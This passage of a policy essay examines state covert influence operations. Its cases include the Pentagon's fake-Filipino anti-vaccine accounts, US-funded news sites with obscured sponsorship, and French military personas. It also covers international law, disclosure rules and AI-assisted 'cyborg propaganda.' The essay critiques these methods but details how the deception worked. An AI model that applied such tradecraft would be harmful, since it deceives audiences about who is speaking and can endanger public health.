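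In March 2020, Chinese officials claimed without evidence that an American service member might have brought the virus to Wuhan. China was also offering masks, ventilators and eventually vaccines to poorer countries. In July, Rodrigo Duterte, the Philippine president and a harsh critic of Washington, asked for early access to a Chinese vaccine and said in the same speech that his country would stop challenging China's expansion in the South China Sea. The United States had no vaccines to offer him. An officer involved in the campaign told Reuters that what remained "was to throw shade on China's".

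General Jonathan Braga, who commanded US special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed for a response. PSYOP soldiers and contractors at an air force base in Tampa then posed as Filipinos online. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched this description, almost all created in summer 2020. Their slogan was "#Chinaangvirus", Tagalog for "China is the virus". In one typical post, the writer said that the virus and the vaccine both came from China and that nobody should trust China. Another post called Chinese masks and vaccines fake.

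US Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, ran its own version for Muslims. It exploited a dispute over whether the vaccines contained pork gelatin, and one image showed a pig made of syringes. Sinovac, the Chinese manufacturer, said its vaccine contained no pig material. Many Islamic authorities held that Muslims could take a life-saving vaccine even if it did.

At least six senior State Department officials objected, arguing that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear or anger. One later said that the United States was "stooping lower than the Chinese". Think Global Health's *U.S. Disinformation Plan Put Geopolitics Above Global Health* points out that the diplomats also objected because they feared losing what influence Washington still had in Manila.

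Their opposition might once have stopped the campaign, because the military used to need embassy approval for psychological operations in peacetime. But in 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat and let commanders bypass the State Department. That year, Congress also explicitly authorised clandestine influence operations outside war zones.

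Facebook's staff easily spotted the fake accounts and warned the Pentagon in summer 2020. The military replied that many of the accounts were used for counterterrorism and promised to stop spreading COVID propaganda, but it didn't stop. Facebook then complained to President Biden's new National Security Council, which by spring 2021 had ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messages. Reuters found that anti-vaccine posts continued through April and other deceptive COVID posts continued into the summer.

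According to a senior defence official, an internal review that began in late 2021 also found political messaging "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military objective. A Pentagon audit found that officers had controlled their contractors too loosely, and it faulted the main one, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. The Pentagon withdrew parts of Esper's order, told commanders to work closely with US diplomats in the target country, and restricted messages aimed at whole populations. In February 2024, General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

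*Pentagon Stands by Secret Anti-Vaccination Disinformation Campaign in Philippines After Reuters Report* records that a Pentagon spokeswoman, Lisa Lawrence, defended the department's process for such operations as "deliberate, methodical, and comprehensive" and pointed to China's own disinformation. But the Pentagon deceived Filipinos, who had not spread that disinformation.

The Pentagon conceded more in private. Interaksyon's *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024), another Reuters report, describes a document of 25 June 2024 about the US reply to Manila, in which the Pentagon admitted "missteps", called the messages "misaligned with our priorities" and said they ended in August 2021. A spokesman then said that the US military was not responsible for the Philippine posts Reuters had quoted, and declined to say whether contractors were. The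 admission and the denial can both be true if contractors ran those accounts, but the government would still be responsible for work it paid them to do.

### What is known about the harm

Nobody knows whether the campaign killed anyone. Timothy Caulfield, a health policy expert at the University of Alberta, told Scientific American that the US government had spread "misinformation that killed people" (*The Pentagon's Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility*). But Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether any of them refused a vaccine as a result.

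The timing looks bad because in June 2021 only 2.1 million of 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, and Duterte was threatening to jail people who refused. But the first doses had arrived only that March, and *Achieving herd immunity against COVID‐19 in the Philippines* attributes low uptake to unequal access and brand preferences as well as hesitancy. Many Filipinos had distrusted vaccines since a dengue vaccine harmed some of the children who received it a few years earlier. They also already had little trust in China, according to Perry World House's *China’s Disinformation Narratives in the Philippines*.

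*Interrogating COVID-19 vaccine intent in the Philippines* reports a January 2021 survey of nearly 7,200 Filipinos. In that survey, 85% lacked confidence in a Chinese vaccine and 66% in a Russian one, while 83% were confident in one from the United States or Europe. The Pentagon wanted this pattern, but a single survey taken about half a year after the accounts appeared can't show how they affected opinion. The participants had also chosen to take part, so they may not represent Filipinos in general.

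The number of deaths the posts may have caused is very uncertain. By 2024, COVID had killed nearly 67,000 Filipinos, or about one in 1,700. The fake accounts together had tens of thousands of followers. Suppose the posts reached 50,000 people and put 1% of them, or 500, off getting vaccinated. If the vaccine would have prevented any COVID deaths among those 500, the expected number of deaths caused by the posts, at the average risk, is roughly 0.3. If reposts carried the message to five million people, it is about 30. The reach and the 1% are guesses, and the average risk may be too low because it includes people who did get vaccinated.

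The calculation also leaves out lost trust in other vaccines. In Pakistan, the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination drive in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. After this became public, people turned against an unrelated polio campaign and attacked its workers. Reuters cites research showing that doubts about one vaccine often spread to others, so the Pentagon may have reduced demand for American vaccines too.

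The virus killed these people, but that does not absolve whoever wrote the posts. Milanovic and Schmitt (2020), in *Cyber Attacks and Cyber (Mis)information Operations*, make a similar point about cyberattacks on health systems. Kicking a lifebelt away from a drowning man so that he will die is murder, even though the water drowns him. Lying about a vaccine is more like shouting that the lifebelt is rotten, because the man then makes his own choice, but the person who shouted still shares the blame for it.

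### Three rules tested on the campaign

Critics have proposed or implied several rules that might have prevented the campaign. A government could ban covert influence operations aimed at its allies, ban all influence operations about public health, or require commanders to weigh the harm to bystanders. The table applies each rule to the real campaign and to two invented operations.

| Operation | No covert influence on allies | No interference with public health | Weigh harm to bystanders |
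|---|---|---|---|
| Posts against Sinovac in the Philippines | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on the estimate |
| Posts about pork in Central Asia | Allowed | Forbidden | Depends on the estimate |
| Invented: fake Filipinos praise American bases | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Invented: a US health agency publishes a signed warning about a faulty vaccine | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |

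The Philippines has a Mutual Defense Treaty with the United States (Regilme 2024, *International relations in public health*). Allies share intelligence and may have to fight for each other, so each has a practical reason not to deceive the other's public. But the diplomats' fears for the alliance have not come true so far. In July 2024, after the campaign became public, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin described "an entirely new chapter" in relations, according to the Washington Examiner's *US admits ‘misstep’ with secret anti-vaccination propaganda campaign in Philippines*.

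The Philippine government had little room to protest. The agenda for the Philippine Senate's *Public Hearing of the Committee on Foreign Relations* (2024) covered both the vaccine campaign and a clash eight days before the hearing, in which the Chinese coast guard rammed a Philippine boat and a Filipino reportedly lost a finger. The Philippines needs American protection against China, so the survival of the alliance does not show that Filipinos thought the campaign acceptable.

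The exception for consent is a more serious weakness in the ally rule, because a government can agree to an operation that harms its own people. An allied authoritarian leader, for example, might welcome American accounts that discredit his critics. The Pentagon's new procedure does not solve this problem. It brings in American diplomats, who can judge how a campaign would affect US interests but do not represent the people it targets.

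The rule also leaves out people in countries that are not allies. Kazakhs, Kyrgyz and Uzbeks, whose countries have no defence treaty with the United States, received the posts about pork, and the lie was no less dangerous to them than to people in allied countries. The ally rule is worth having as an extra precaution, but it can't be the main protection for foreigners.

A rule against interfering with public health would have covered everyone the campaign targeted. The CIA promised in 2014 not to use immunisation programmes as cover for its operations, but that promise did not bind the Pentagon and was about spying rather than messaging. The Center for Global Development's *It's Time to Ban Intelligence Operations from Interfering in Public Health* proposes amending Executive Order 12333, which restricts US intelligence activities, so that no intelligence or psychological warfare operation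 may "involve or interfere with public health efforts".

A government with evidence that a rival's vaccine is bad can publish it through its health agency, where foreign doctors can check it, and posing as Filipinos adds nothing to that evidence. This applies even to the Chinese vaccines, which researchers found less effective than Pfizer's and Moderna's, although the World Health Organization approved them all. The rule should drop the word "involve," which would stop PSYOP soldiers from helping a health ministry that asked for them. It would also be safer in a statute, since a president can rewrite an executive order and Esper needed only a secret order to remove the diplomats' veto.

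Weighing harm to bystanders would probably have failed here, though it sounds like the most reasonable of the three rules and resembles the proportionality test that armies apply to attacks. "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective," an officer told Reuters. Had the planners looked, they would have had to weigh an estimate somewhere between less than one death and dozens against a vague hope of lowering China's standing. People who want to run a campaign tend to pick the low estimate. Weighing is useful as a further check on operations that the other rules allow, such as a true message that might start a stampede.

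The limit on allied publics should therefore bar a government from running covert influence operations on an ally's people without the ally's consent, and from lying to them even if the ally consents. A separate red line should forbid any influence operation, in any country, that discourages people from using medical care, except for warnings that a health authority issues under its own name. Neither rule would prevent the use of a fake Kazakh persona to praise American investment, so the rule on sponsorship has to cover such personas.

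### What international law forbids in peacetime

International law prohibits intervention in another state's affairs, but it defines intervention narrowly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that intervention is wrongful when a state coerces another on matters the other may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Persuasion usually falls outside this definition because the people it reaches can still reject it.

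Milanovic and Schmitt suggest when influence might become coercion in a pandemic. They would call it coercive for a foreign state to announce falsely that a hospital has stopped taking COVID patients, because that blocks part of the government's plan. False claims about test results, or a call to relax health measures, may only influence people, even if harm follows. By this test, the campaign in the Philippines was probably not unlawful intervention, because Duterte's government could still buy Sinovac's vaccine and offer it to everyone. However, they stress that the point at which influence becomes coercion is unsettled.

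A state might instead claim that a lie which makes its people ill violates its sovereignty. Milanovic and Schmitt accept this claim in principle, but lawyers disagree about whether sovereignty is a binding rule of its own. Hathaway (2021), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic*, calls it a "(non-)rule".

Human rights law fits this wrong better because the victims are people, not states. Milanovic and Schmitt argue that a government violates the rights to life and health if it knowingly spreads falsehoods that damage health, whether it lies to its own people or to foreigners. As with freedom of thought, it is unclear whether a state owes these duties to people abroad. The Human Rights Committee decided in 2018 that the right to life covers people whom a state's activities affect in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". The European Court of Human Rights has read its treaty much more narrowly,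 holding in one case that even bombing people abroad did not bring them under it. The United States has resisted applying human rights treaties abroad at all.

Even under the committee's broad test, a Filipino family would have to show that the posts contributed to a death. The Philippine Senate committee planned to ask whether the campaign had broken international law and what remedies the country had. The campaign may have broken existing international law, but that law gives the Philippines hardly any remedies.

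No special rule applies to elections, but they make the distinction between coercion and persuasion easier to see. Everyone agrees that a foreign state that alters a vote count has intervened unlawfully. Whether spreading false stories about a candidate is unlawful is disputed, partly because states have interfered in foreign elections for so long. *Does Foreign Electoral Interference Violate International Law?* reports that the United States and the Soviet Union meddled in foreign elections "almost routinely" during the Cold War. Bubeck and Marinov, in *Process or Candidate*, found outside interventions in one of every three elections.

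Some writers defend foreign influence on elections. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quoted by Outside the Beltway, argues that an idea's origin "says nothing about its validity". It gives the example of a country voting on whether to introduce slavery, where it would be strange to blame foreigners for arguing against it. This is a good defence of open argument, but it does not cover forged documents or invented voters.

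In *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion* (2018), Fabre defends even disinformation about candidates under certain conditions. Some election may be terrible enough to meet those conditions, but the government that wants to interfere would decide whether it did, as with claims of emergency. A ban on covert or false messages about foreign elections should therefore be absolute. Foreign voters have the same claim to judge their own government as voters in the interfering state have to judge theirs.

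Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the one provision that names propaganda, requires states to prohibit "any propaganda for war" by law. The Human Rights Committee interprets this as covering propaganda that threatens or leads to aggression or another breach of the peace contrary to the UN Charter, whether its aims are domestic or foreign. The prohibition does not extend to arguing for self-defence.

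The article would cover a government that used AI-made videos of invented atrocities to build support for invading a neighbour. It does not cover most influence operations, which aim to bring about a friendlier government or reduce an enemy's recruitment. The vaccine posts were not propaganda for war. The phrase "China is the virus" is closer to the national hatred covered by the article's second paragraph, but that paragraph applies only to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States also ratified the Covenant with a reservation that article 20 does not require it to restrict speech its constitution protects. That reservation was meant to protect citizens, so it would be a weak excuse for a government's own propaganda.

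### The French doctrine

France published its own limits in 2021. The Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Éléments publics de doctrine militaire de lutte informatique d'influence (L2I)* sets out how the armed forces may use online influence to detect and counter attacks on their reputation, promote their work, gather intelligence and deceive adversaries.

The doctrine confines these operations strictly to military operations outside French territory. In peacetime, they must respect the UN Charter and the principle of non-interference. Influencing foreign electoral processes, for example, is "not conceivable" ("pas envisageable"), according to a footnote. In armed conflict, the law of war applies, including its rules on distinction and proportionality, and each operation needs its own rules of engagement.

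The footnote on elections is the best part of the French doctrine. It is clearer than international law, under which it is disputed whether states may spread false stories about candidates, and it makes no exception for elections that matter greatly to France. The rest of the doctrine gives the armed forces wide discretion. They may use "ruse" to discredit an information attack, and may try to persuade "the actors in a crisis" to behave as France wishes. The doctrine does not mention allied publics or public health, and it has no rule against posing as a local civilian. A note on technology anticipates automated avatars that interact with real people's accounts, but the doctrine sets no limit on their use.

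In December 2020, Facebook removed 84 accounts, along with some pages and groups, after tracing them to people associated with the French military. Gleicher and Agranovich (2020) report in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from France and Russia* that the operators posed as locals, mainly in Mali and the Central African Republic. In one post, they called Russian imperialists "a gangrene on Mali". They also argued with fake accounts from a rival Russian network, and each side accused the other of being fake.

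France was fighting jihadists in Mali with the Malian government's agreement, so the operators posing as Malians were addressing the public of a partner country. The doctrine would probably allow this as a ruse against a Russian information attack. Its footnote might have ruled out some posts in the Central African Republic, where the operators wrote about Russian interference shortly before an election. But they could have argued that they were defending the vote, and the doctrine does not settle whether defending a vote counts as influencing it.

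*France Doubles Down on Countering Foreign Interference Ahead of Key Elections* (Laudrain, 2021) reports that when Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, presented the doctrine, she said France would offer a "sincere and convincing narrative". That standard is stricter than the doctrine's text and would rule out the fake Malian personas, because they deceived people about who was speaking.

French thinking has since moved in her direction, at least on paper. In *Convaincre pour vaincre*, Bansept (2026) says disinformation contributed directly to France's withdrawal from the Sahel, yet argues that democracies must keep to law and truth and accept the tactical disadvantage. That disadvantage would have been small in the case of the network Facebook removed, since only about 4,700 accounts followed the French pages, compared with 263,000 for the Russian network they were fighting in the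 Central African Republic.

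## Hidden, obscured and disclosed sponsorship

A fake Kazakh persona that praises American investment misleads people about who is talking to them, even though it endangers nobody's health and deceives no treaty ally. Readers need to know who sponsored a message to judge how far to trust it. A government can disclose its sponsorship plainly, disclose it where few will look, hide it, or name a false sponsor.

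### Four degrees of disclosure

Suppose a Chinese company is two years late in building a port for another country, and the US military wants people there to know. The table gives four ways the military could post this true story.

| Sponsorship | Older term | What a person who sees the post finds |
|---|---|---|
| Named with the message | White | "US Southern Command" next to the text |
| Named only on a back page | None | The name of a news site, whose About page mentions American funding |
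| Hidden | Grey | The name of a news site that mentions no sponsor anywhere |
| Falsely assigned | Black | The name of a local dockworker who does not exist |

White propaganda gives its true source, grey propaganda leaves the source unclear, and black propaganda gives a false one. Some writers use "black" more narrowly. *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13* (2020) describes it as propaganda "designed to make the victim appear to be the perpetrator", which would cover a forged statement from the Chinese company but not the dockworker. The broader meaning is more useful for a rule about sponsorship, because both cases mislead readers about who is speaking. This is worse than leaving the source out, since readers of an unsigned leaflet at least know that they don't know who wrote it.

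The old terms "white" and "grey" don't clearly cover a message whose sponsor is named only on an out-of-the-way page. Officials can call the message white because the notice exists, but it is grey to someone who sees only the post. Much of the US military's recent online work discloses its sponsor this way.

### From open sites to fake accounts

In 2008, US Special Operations Command invited contractors to run the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, a set of foreign-language news sites. The contract went to General Dynamics IT, which Pentagon auditors later faulted for doing too little to hide its fake accounts. The company set up ten sites for readers in the Middle East and South Asia and filled them with articles by local freelancers, according to The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026).

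Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who has investigated these networks for years, writes in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026) that the early sites openly acknowledged their military sponsorship. Roy Revie, who studied the initiative for his doctorate, still thought the sites deceived people. In a 2015 paper quoted by The Intercept, he argued that they used journalism as camouflage, since most readers never look up who funds a news site. In his view, the design let the Pentagon claim full transparency while "putting the onus onto the user".

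Congress cut off funding for the sites in 2014, but many came back under new names. Al-Shorfa, for example, became Al-Mashareq. The new versions still named US Central Command as their sponsor, though usually only on an About page.

Someone was also running fake accounts. Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of them in the summer of 2022 and gave the data to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published *Unheard Voice* (2022), co-written by DiResta. Graphika, a social media analysis company, has also worked for the Pentagon, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate.

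Twitter's data covered 146 accounts, some of them openly connected to the web initiative. The covert ones posed as private individuals, with computer-generated faces, or as independent news outlets. They praised American aid, criticised Russia, China and Iran, and sometimes linked to the military's own sites. One account that posed as a person in Iraq had previously claimed to work for the US military. In three of the four regional groups, accounts almost always posted in the first second of a minute, which suggests automation.

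The tweets drew little response, averaging 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets each, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data publicly declared their connection to the military. Secrecy evidently did little for the covert accounts, but this doesn't prove that openness attracts followers, since people may follow an official account simply to get official news.

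The next month Colin Kahl, the under secretary of defense for policy, told the commands that run online psychological operations to account for their activities. Officials in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon had complained about the methods, according to The Hill's *Pentagon orders audit of clandestine information warfare*. A Pentagon spokesman confirmed the review but would not say whether the accounts were the military's, Malay Mail (2022) reported. DiResta explains that officials worried about false claims, but also that fake personas could damage American credibility even when their posts were true, because someone who discovers that a speaker was invented will doubt everything the speaker said.

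### Paying for an audience

It is unclear what the review changed, but the sites that appeared from 2023 onwards work differently. DiResta identified seven that share the same code, including Al-Fassel in Arabic, Pishtaz News in Farsi, Kontur Novosti in Russian and Entorno Diario, which published in Spanish, English and Portuguese for Latin America until 2025. She found no sign that fake accounts promoted the sites, whose operators bought advertisements instead.

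The disclosure also became vaguer. The About pages of Al-Fassel and Pishtaz describe an international media organisation "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government". The Intercept found from archived copies that the older sites still running stopped naming Central Command and adopted the same words after *Unheard Voice* came out. A reader who finds the notice might reasonably take the site for a civilian broadcaster such as Voice of America.

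The difference matters most to Iranians, because the US military went to war with their country in February 2026. On 27 March, Pishtaz warned Iranian fighters on X, "You will be systematically annihilated". An army can lawfully send its enemy such a warning, but it is strange for a newspaper to address its readers this way. Neither site carried a notice on Instagram, and on YouTube viewers had to open an About section to find one.

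The advertising succeeded in getting posts onto people's screens. The sites' main accounts on X collected more than 67 million views. Over 56 million of these went to 227 posts on Entorno Diario's Spanish account, or roughly 247,000 views per post. Its English account published similar material and averaged 18 views per post. A view on X can last a second, so these figures are very weak evidence of persuasion, but they show how cheaply a government can now get its messages seen despite the lack of interest that made the fake accounts fail.

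A sponsorship notice on a website's About page reaches few of the people who see the site's promoted posts. Suppose a million people see a post, 1% of them click through, and 2% of those open the About page. Only 200 people, or one in 5,000, would learn who paid. The percentages are guesses, but everyone who stays on X would miss the notice.

Specialists also used the sites. An article in the journal *Survival* cited Al-Fassel on the Houthis, and a Swedish defence research agency relied partly on an Al-Fassel story about Islamic State. It seems more likely that these researchers never saw the notice than that they read it and cited the site anyway. Umud Shokri, an energy analyst whom Al-Fassel quoted, told The Intercept that he had not given the site an interview and knew of no connection between it and the US government.

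*The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (Biddle, 2026) describes another site, La Tilde, which appeared in 2026 and mixes personal finance advice with praise for American military operations, in Spanish and English. One article calls the capture of Venezuela's president "The Perfect Operation". La Tilde uses the same funding notice, again on its About page, and names no staff, although it claims to employ dozens of freelancers.

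At least some of La Tilde appears to be AI-generated. A detection service flagged several articles, but this is only suggestive because such services sometimes flag human writing. The pictures are better evidence, because one had part of the prompt in its file name. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, told Biddle that the operators probably meant to build an audience with generic material and then slip in the propaganda. If so, the finance articles make the notice even less useful, because someone who came to read about instant payments has no reason to wonder whether a military runs the site.

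### Who gave the orders

An admission that the US government pays for a site does not establish which part of the government decides what the site publishes. The evidence about who was behind the 2022 fake accounts was even weaker. In August that year, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory called the origin of the covert campaigns "unclear", and later press accounts overstated their certainty. In November, Meta (2022) reported links to "individuals associated with the US military". That phrase could mean soldiers or contractors, and it does not identify who directed them.

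| Claim about the later sites | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The US government pays for Al-Fassel, Pishtaz and La Tilde | Notices on their own About pages | Admitted |
| General Dynamics IT advertises all seven linked sites | Google's public register of advertisers | Documented |
| The seven sites descend from the military's earlier ones | Four share a web-tracking tag with Al-Mashareq, which named Central Command as its sponsor | Strong inference |
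| Somebody paid to promote posts on X | Accounts with few followers got huge view counts, which then collapsed | Inference, as X has no full advertising archive |
| Central Command directs Al-Fassel and Pishtaz | Both often repeat its press releases, and Pishtaz follows its accounts | Plausible but unproven |
| Special Operations Command South runs La Tilde | One unnamed defence official | Reported but unconfirmed |

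DiResta treats the advertising records cautiously because they do not prove who assigned the work or controlled the articles. When Biddle asked Special Operations Command South about La Tilde, its spokesman replied with the text of the site's About page. US Southern Command, which coordinates American forces in the region, denied funding or operating the site. The denial and the unnamed official's account could both be true if the money and orders came through Special Operations Command.

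Outsiders had to compare web code, error pages and advertising registers to learn even this much. A notice that reads only "Funded by the US government" therefore discloses too little. It should name the agency that directs the message, so that people know whom to complain to and whether that agency is fighting a war in their country.

### Why checking the claims does not find the sponsor

Some people who saw these posts were suspicious and tried to check them with Grok, a chatbot that X users can ask about any post. DiResta found about 31 replies in which Grok checked Entorno Diario's posts for 24 users, on subjects including mining, Chinese spying in Cuba and deforestation. One user questioned Grok over four posts about the site's claim that China was driving deforestation in Bolivia, and concluded that cattle were the main cause. This was good checking, but it did not reveal that the US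 government had paid for the claim.

In the replies DiResta reviewed, Grok never identified any of the sites as American-funded. It assessed each claim separately, and most of Entorno Diario's claims were accurate in a sample she audited. "The port is two years late" is equally true whether a local reporter or a foreign army publishes it, but the source should affect how a reader takes it. A local reporter might also have covered the Chinese projects that finished on time, but none of the Entorno Diario articles DiResta recovered seemed to show China's role in the region favourably, though about 70% mentioned China. Checking posts one at a time cannot reveal this pattern.

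Knowing the sponsor may matter more for foreign news than for local news. Carter and Carter (2021) argue in *Questioning More* that beliefs about foreign affairs are more susceptible to foreign propaganda than beliefs about conditions at home. People can check some claims about local conditions for themselves, such as whether their street has potholes.

Asking a chatbot who funded the site might have helped, because the notice was public and the chatbot could have found it by looking up the site. One user did ask, in Spanish, who was paying to advertise a post. But most people ask about funding only once they suspect something, and even then they may guess wrong. One user asked Grok three times whether Al-Fassel was "Zionist". In a note attached to one of Entorno Diario's posts, other users blamed bot farms run by a government's supporters. DiResta found only one person who correctly identified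 the funding as American.

These wrong guesses harm people who had nothing to do with the posts. If a government obscures its sponsorship, suspicious readers will blame somebody else, which has the same effect as black propaganda even if nobody intended it.

### What labels do to persuasion

Sponsors' common fear that a label will ruin their message looks exaggerated for labels about AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that the writer was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

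Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by about 0.1 points, with a margin of error of nearly 2 points. The label could therefore weaken the effect slightly, but not enough to spoil a campaign. The test favoured AI because the label called the model an expert and few people had strong views on the policies. Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

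Other experiments have found a larger negative effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people found the same arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, people disliked vaccine messages when they knew AI had written them. An AI label probably reduces persuasion more when it replaces a doctor's name than when the message would otherwise have no named source.

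A "made with AI" label doesn't show who sponsored a post, which could come from a student or from Central Command.

The evidence on naming a state as the sponsor is harder to interpret. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, built a copy of TikTok and had about 8,600 Americans use it for four minutes. One group's feed included videos by pro-China influencers, another's included Chinese state media, and a third group saw nothing about China. The influencers made people more favourable to China, by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale for each extra minute watched. State media made them angrier and less favourable to China, by 0.05 points a minute on the favourability scale.

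The two groups watched different videos, so this result doesn't prove that a state's name puts people off. The most effective influencers showed modern cities and electric cars, while two of the state videos that backfired most showed Chinese officials attacking American policy. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message. To do that, they would have to show people the same video with and without the sponsor's name. They also cite an earlier experiment in 19 countries, in which videos from CGTN, China's state broadcaster, did improve opinions of China, so an openly state-run channel can evidently persuade people when its content is attractive.

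### Whether disclosure defeats the purpose

An officer might object that none of this helps where people hate the United States, because they will scroll past anything an American command signs. Russia seems to share this worry. US officials made the American arm of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, register as a foreign agent. In 2019 Facebook removed hundreds of supposedly independent news pages run by employees of Sputnik, RT's sister brand, and CNN reported that an RT subsidiary was secretly funding videos for young left-leaning viewers, according to Michigan Public (2024). OCCRP's *Banned Russian Channel RT Secretly Pays Video Bloggers Who Promote Kremlin Narratives* reports that RT later turned to secretly paying video bloggers. One channel in the investigation had nearly 300,000 subscribers and promised "authentic, balanced, and unbiased content".

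The objection may well be right that disclosure makes a message less persuasive, but that is a poor defence of concealment. When people would reject a message if they knew who sent it, the government is getting their agreement by deception, and the better the concealment works, the more people it deceives. Their distrust of the government may be unfair, but deceiving them gives them a real reason for it.

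Concealment also causes harm that rarely falls on its planners. Repressive governments often accuse local journalists of working for the US government. Each exposed front makes that accusation easier to believe, and the journalists who suffer for it never agreed to take the risk. In *The Case Against Covert Western Propaganda*, Uren (2022) concludes that liberal democracies should not run covert influence campaigns on social media at all.

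A distrusted government can still publish material that people don't have to take on trust, such as satellite photographs, court records or the text of a contract. It will persuade fewer people this way than by hiding its role, at least at first, but the difference may be small, given how few people responded to the covert accounts in *Unheard Voice*.

The limit should therefore require a government to name the responsible agency on every post, video and advertisement, in the language of the message, where someone who sees only that item will notice it. A link to an About page should not be enough. For messages to civilians, this requirement should be a red line.

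### Three hard cases

Local writers may be in danger if anyone learns who they are. DiResta counted 55 names on articles across the seven sites and could not verify 31 of them. A few look like jokes, including a Chinese rendering of Garfield the cat, but others may be pseudonyms that protect real people. A rule about disclosing sponsorship still allows pseudonyms, since readers need to know that Central Command published an article much more than they need to know who wrote it.

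Writers must also know who is paying them. A freelancer who believes he is working for an ordinary news site can't judge what will happen to him if the police find out. The case is harder when a foreign government funds an independent newspaper and naming the donor would put everyone who works there at risk. Secrecy protects them only until somebody leaks the accounts, and then the police have evidence of hidden foreign money. The newspaper should either disclose the funding and publish from abroad, or turn the money down. Some good reporting will be lost, which is the least comfortable result of the rule.

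Wartime broadcasts to enemy soldiers deserve an exception. Most surrender appeals identify their sponsor anyway, since a soldier has to know whom to surrender to. Imitating an enemy commander's voice clearly misattributes the message, but soldiers fighting each other have to expect tricks. The exception should cover only broadcasts to enemy forces in combat, on channels few civilians use, and a senior commander should approve each use. It should never allow a unit to pose as the Red Cross or any other relief organisation, because soldiers who stop trusting such groups may shoot at them. A station that poses as the enemy country's civilian news service should not qualify either, since most of its listeners would be civilians.

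The last case involves real citizens posting messages that a state has written. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call this "cyborg propaganda". An organiser sends out an instruction, such as "oppose the tax bill". An AI model writes a different post for each participant in that person's usual style, and the participant publishes it with a couple of taps. Every account belongs to a real person and no two posts match, so neither friends nor the site's software can easily tell that the posts have a single source.

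Such tools are already on sale. One, LogiVote, writes comments for people to post on their own accounts and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. It sells to election campaigners, but a defence ministry could use the same method. Kunst and colleagues rightly say that the audience is deceived about whether the person who posted the message thought of it independently, not about whether a real person posted it.

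Participants' freedom of speech matters a great deal, and the researchers discuss the possibility that these tools let ordinary people pool their influence, as a union does. That argument is stronger for a citizens' group than for a government, which already has press offices and official accounts. In any case, the rule should restrict only the government. Officials may publish a signed statement and invite people to share it under the government's name. They should not write posts for people to present as their own, or pay people to post without a visible disclosure. US government auditors already treat an agency's ghostwritten posts as covert propaganda when they are aimed at Americans.

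Someone who reads a government's case, finds it convincing and repeats it in their own words has no sponsor to disclose. Some of the pro-China influencers may be doing this. Some may also praise China simply for the income from their videos, which Incerti and colleagues estimate is typically $400 to $800 a month. The rule would apply to them only if the Chinese government paid them or told them what to post.

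## Falsehood, deepfakes and misleading use of true facts

A government can identify itself as the source of a message and still lie in it. Knowing the source helps readers decide how far to trust the message, but those who trust the government will believe the lie. Governments therefore need limits on misleading content as well as on hidden sponsorship. Those limits have to cover false statements, fabricated recordings and true facts used to mislead.

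### Four versions of one story

Suppose rebels fire a mortar shell that lands beside a market and injures three people. The army fighting them could tell the public about it in four ways.

| Kind of message | Example | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Rebels killed forty people at the market." | Nobody died |
| Fabricated recording | An AI-made video of bodies among the stalls | No camera recorded the scene |
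| True facts arranged to mislead | "Rebels shelled the market on Monday. By Tuesday the hospital had no blood left." | A broken refrigerator caused the shortage |
| Honest but one-sided case | "Rebels shelled the market on Monday and injured three people." | Nothing, although the army shelled another market the week before |

A fabricated recording can mislead people even about something that happened. If the shell really had killed forty people and nobody had filmed it, viewers of the AI-made video would still wrongly believe that a camera had been there. The White House's altered arrest photograph was a similar fabrication, which added tears to an image of a real arrest. People treat recordings as evidence, and *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that they can no longer reliably tell AI-made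 images, audio and video from real ones.

True statements arranged to imply something false are the hardest to catch, because a fact-checker who checks each sentence separately will find nothing wrong. Presenting only the facts that support one side is ordinary advocacy. Governments, lawyers and charities do it all the time, and a rule against it would prohibit most of what governments publish.

### The strictest proposed rule

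On 3 March 2017, four international monitors of free expression adopted the *Joint Declaration on Freedom of Expression and "Fake News", Disinformation and Propaganda* in Vienna. They worked for the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The declaration says that state actors should not "make, sponsor, encourage or further disseminate" statements that they know or reasonably should know to be false, or that show a reckless disregard for verifiable information.

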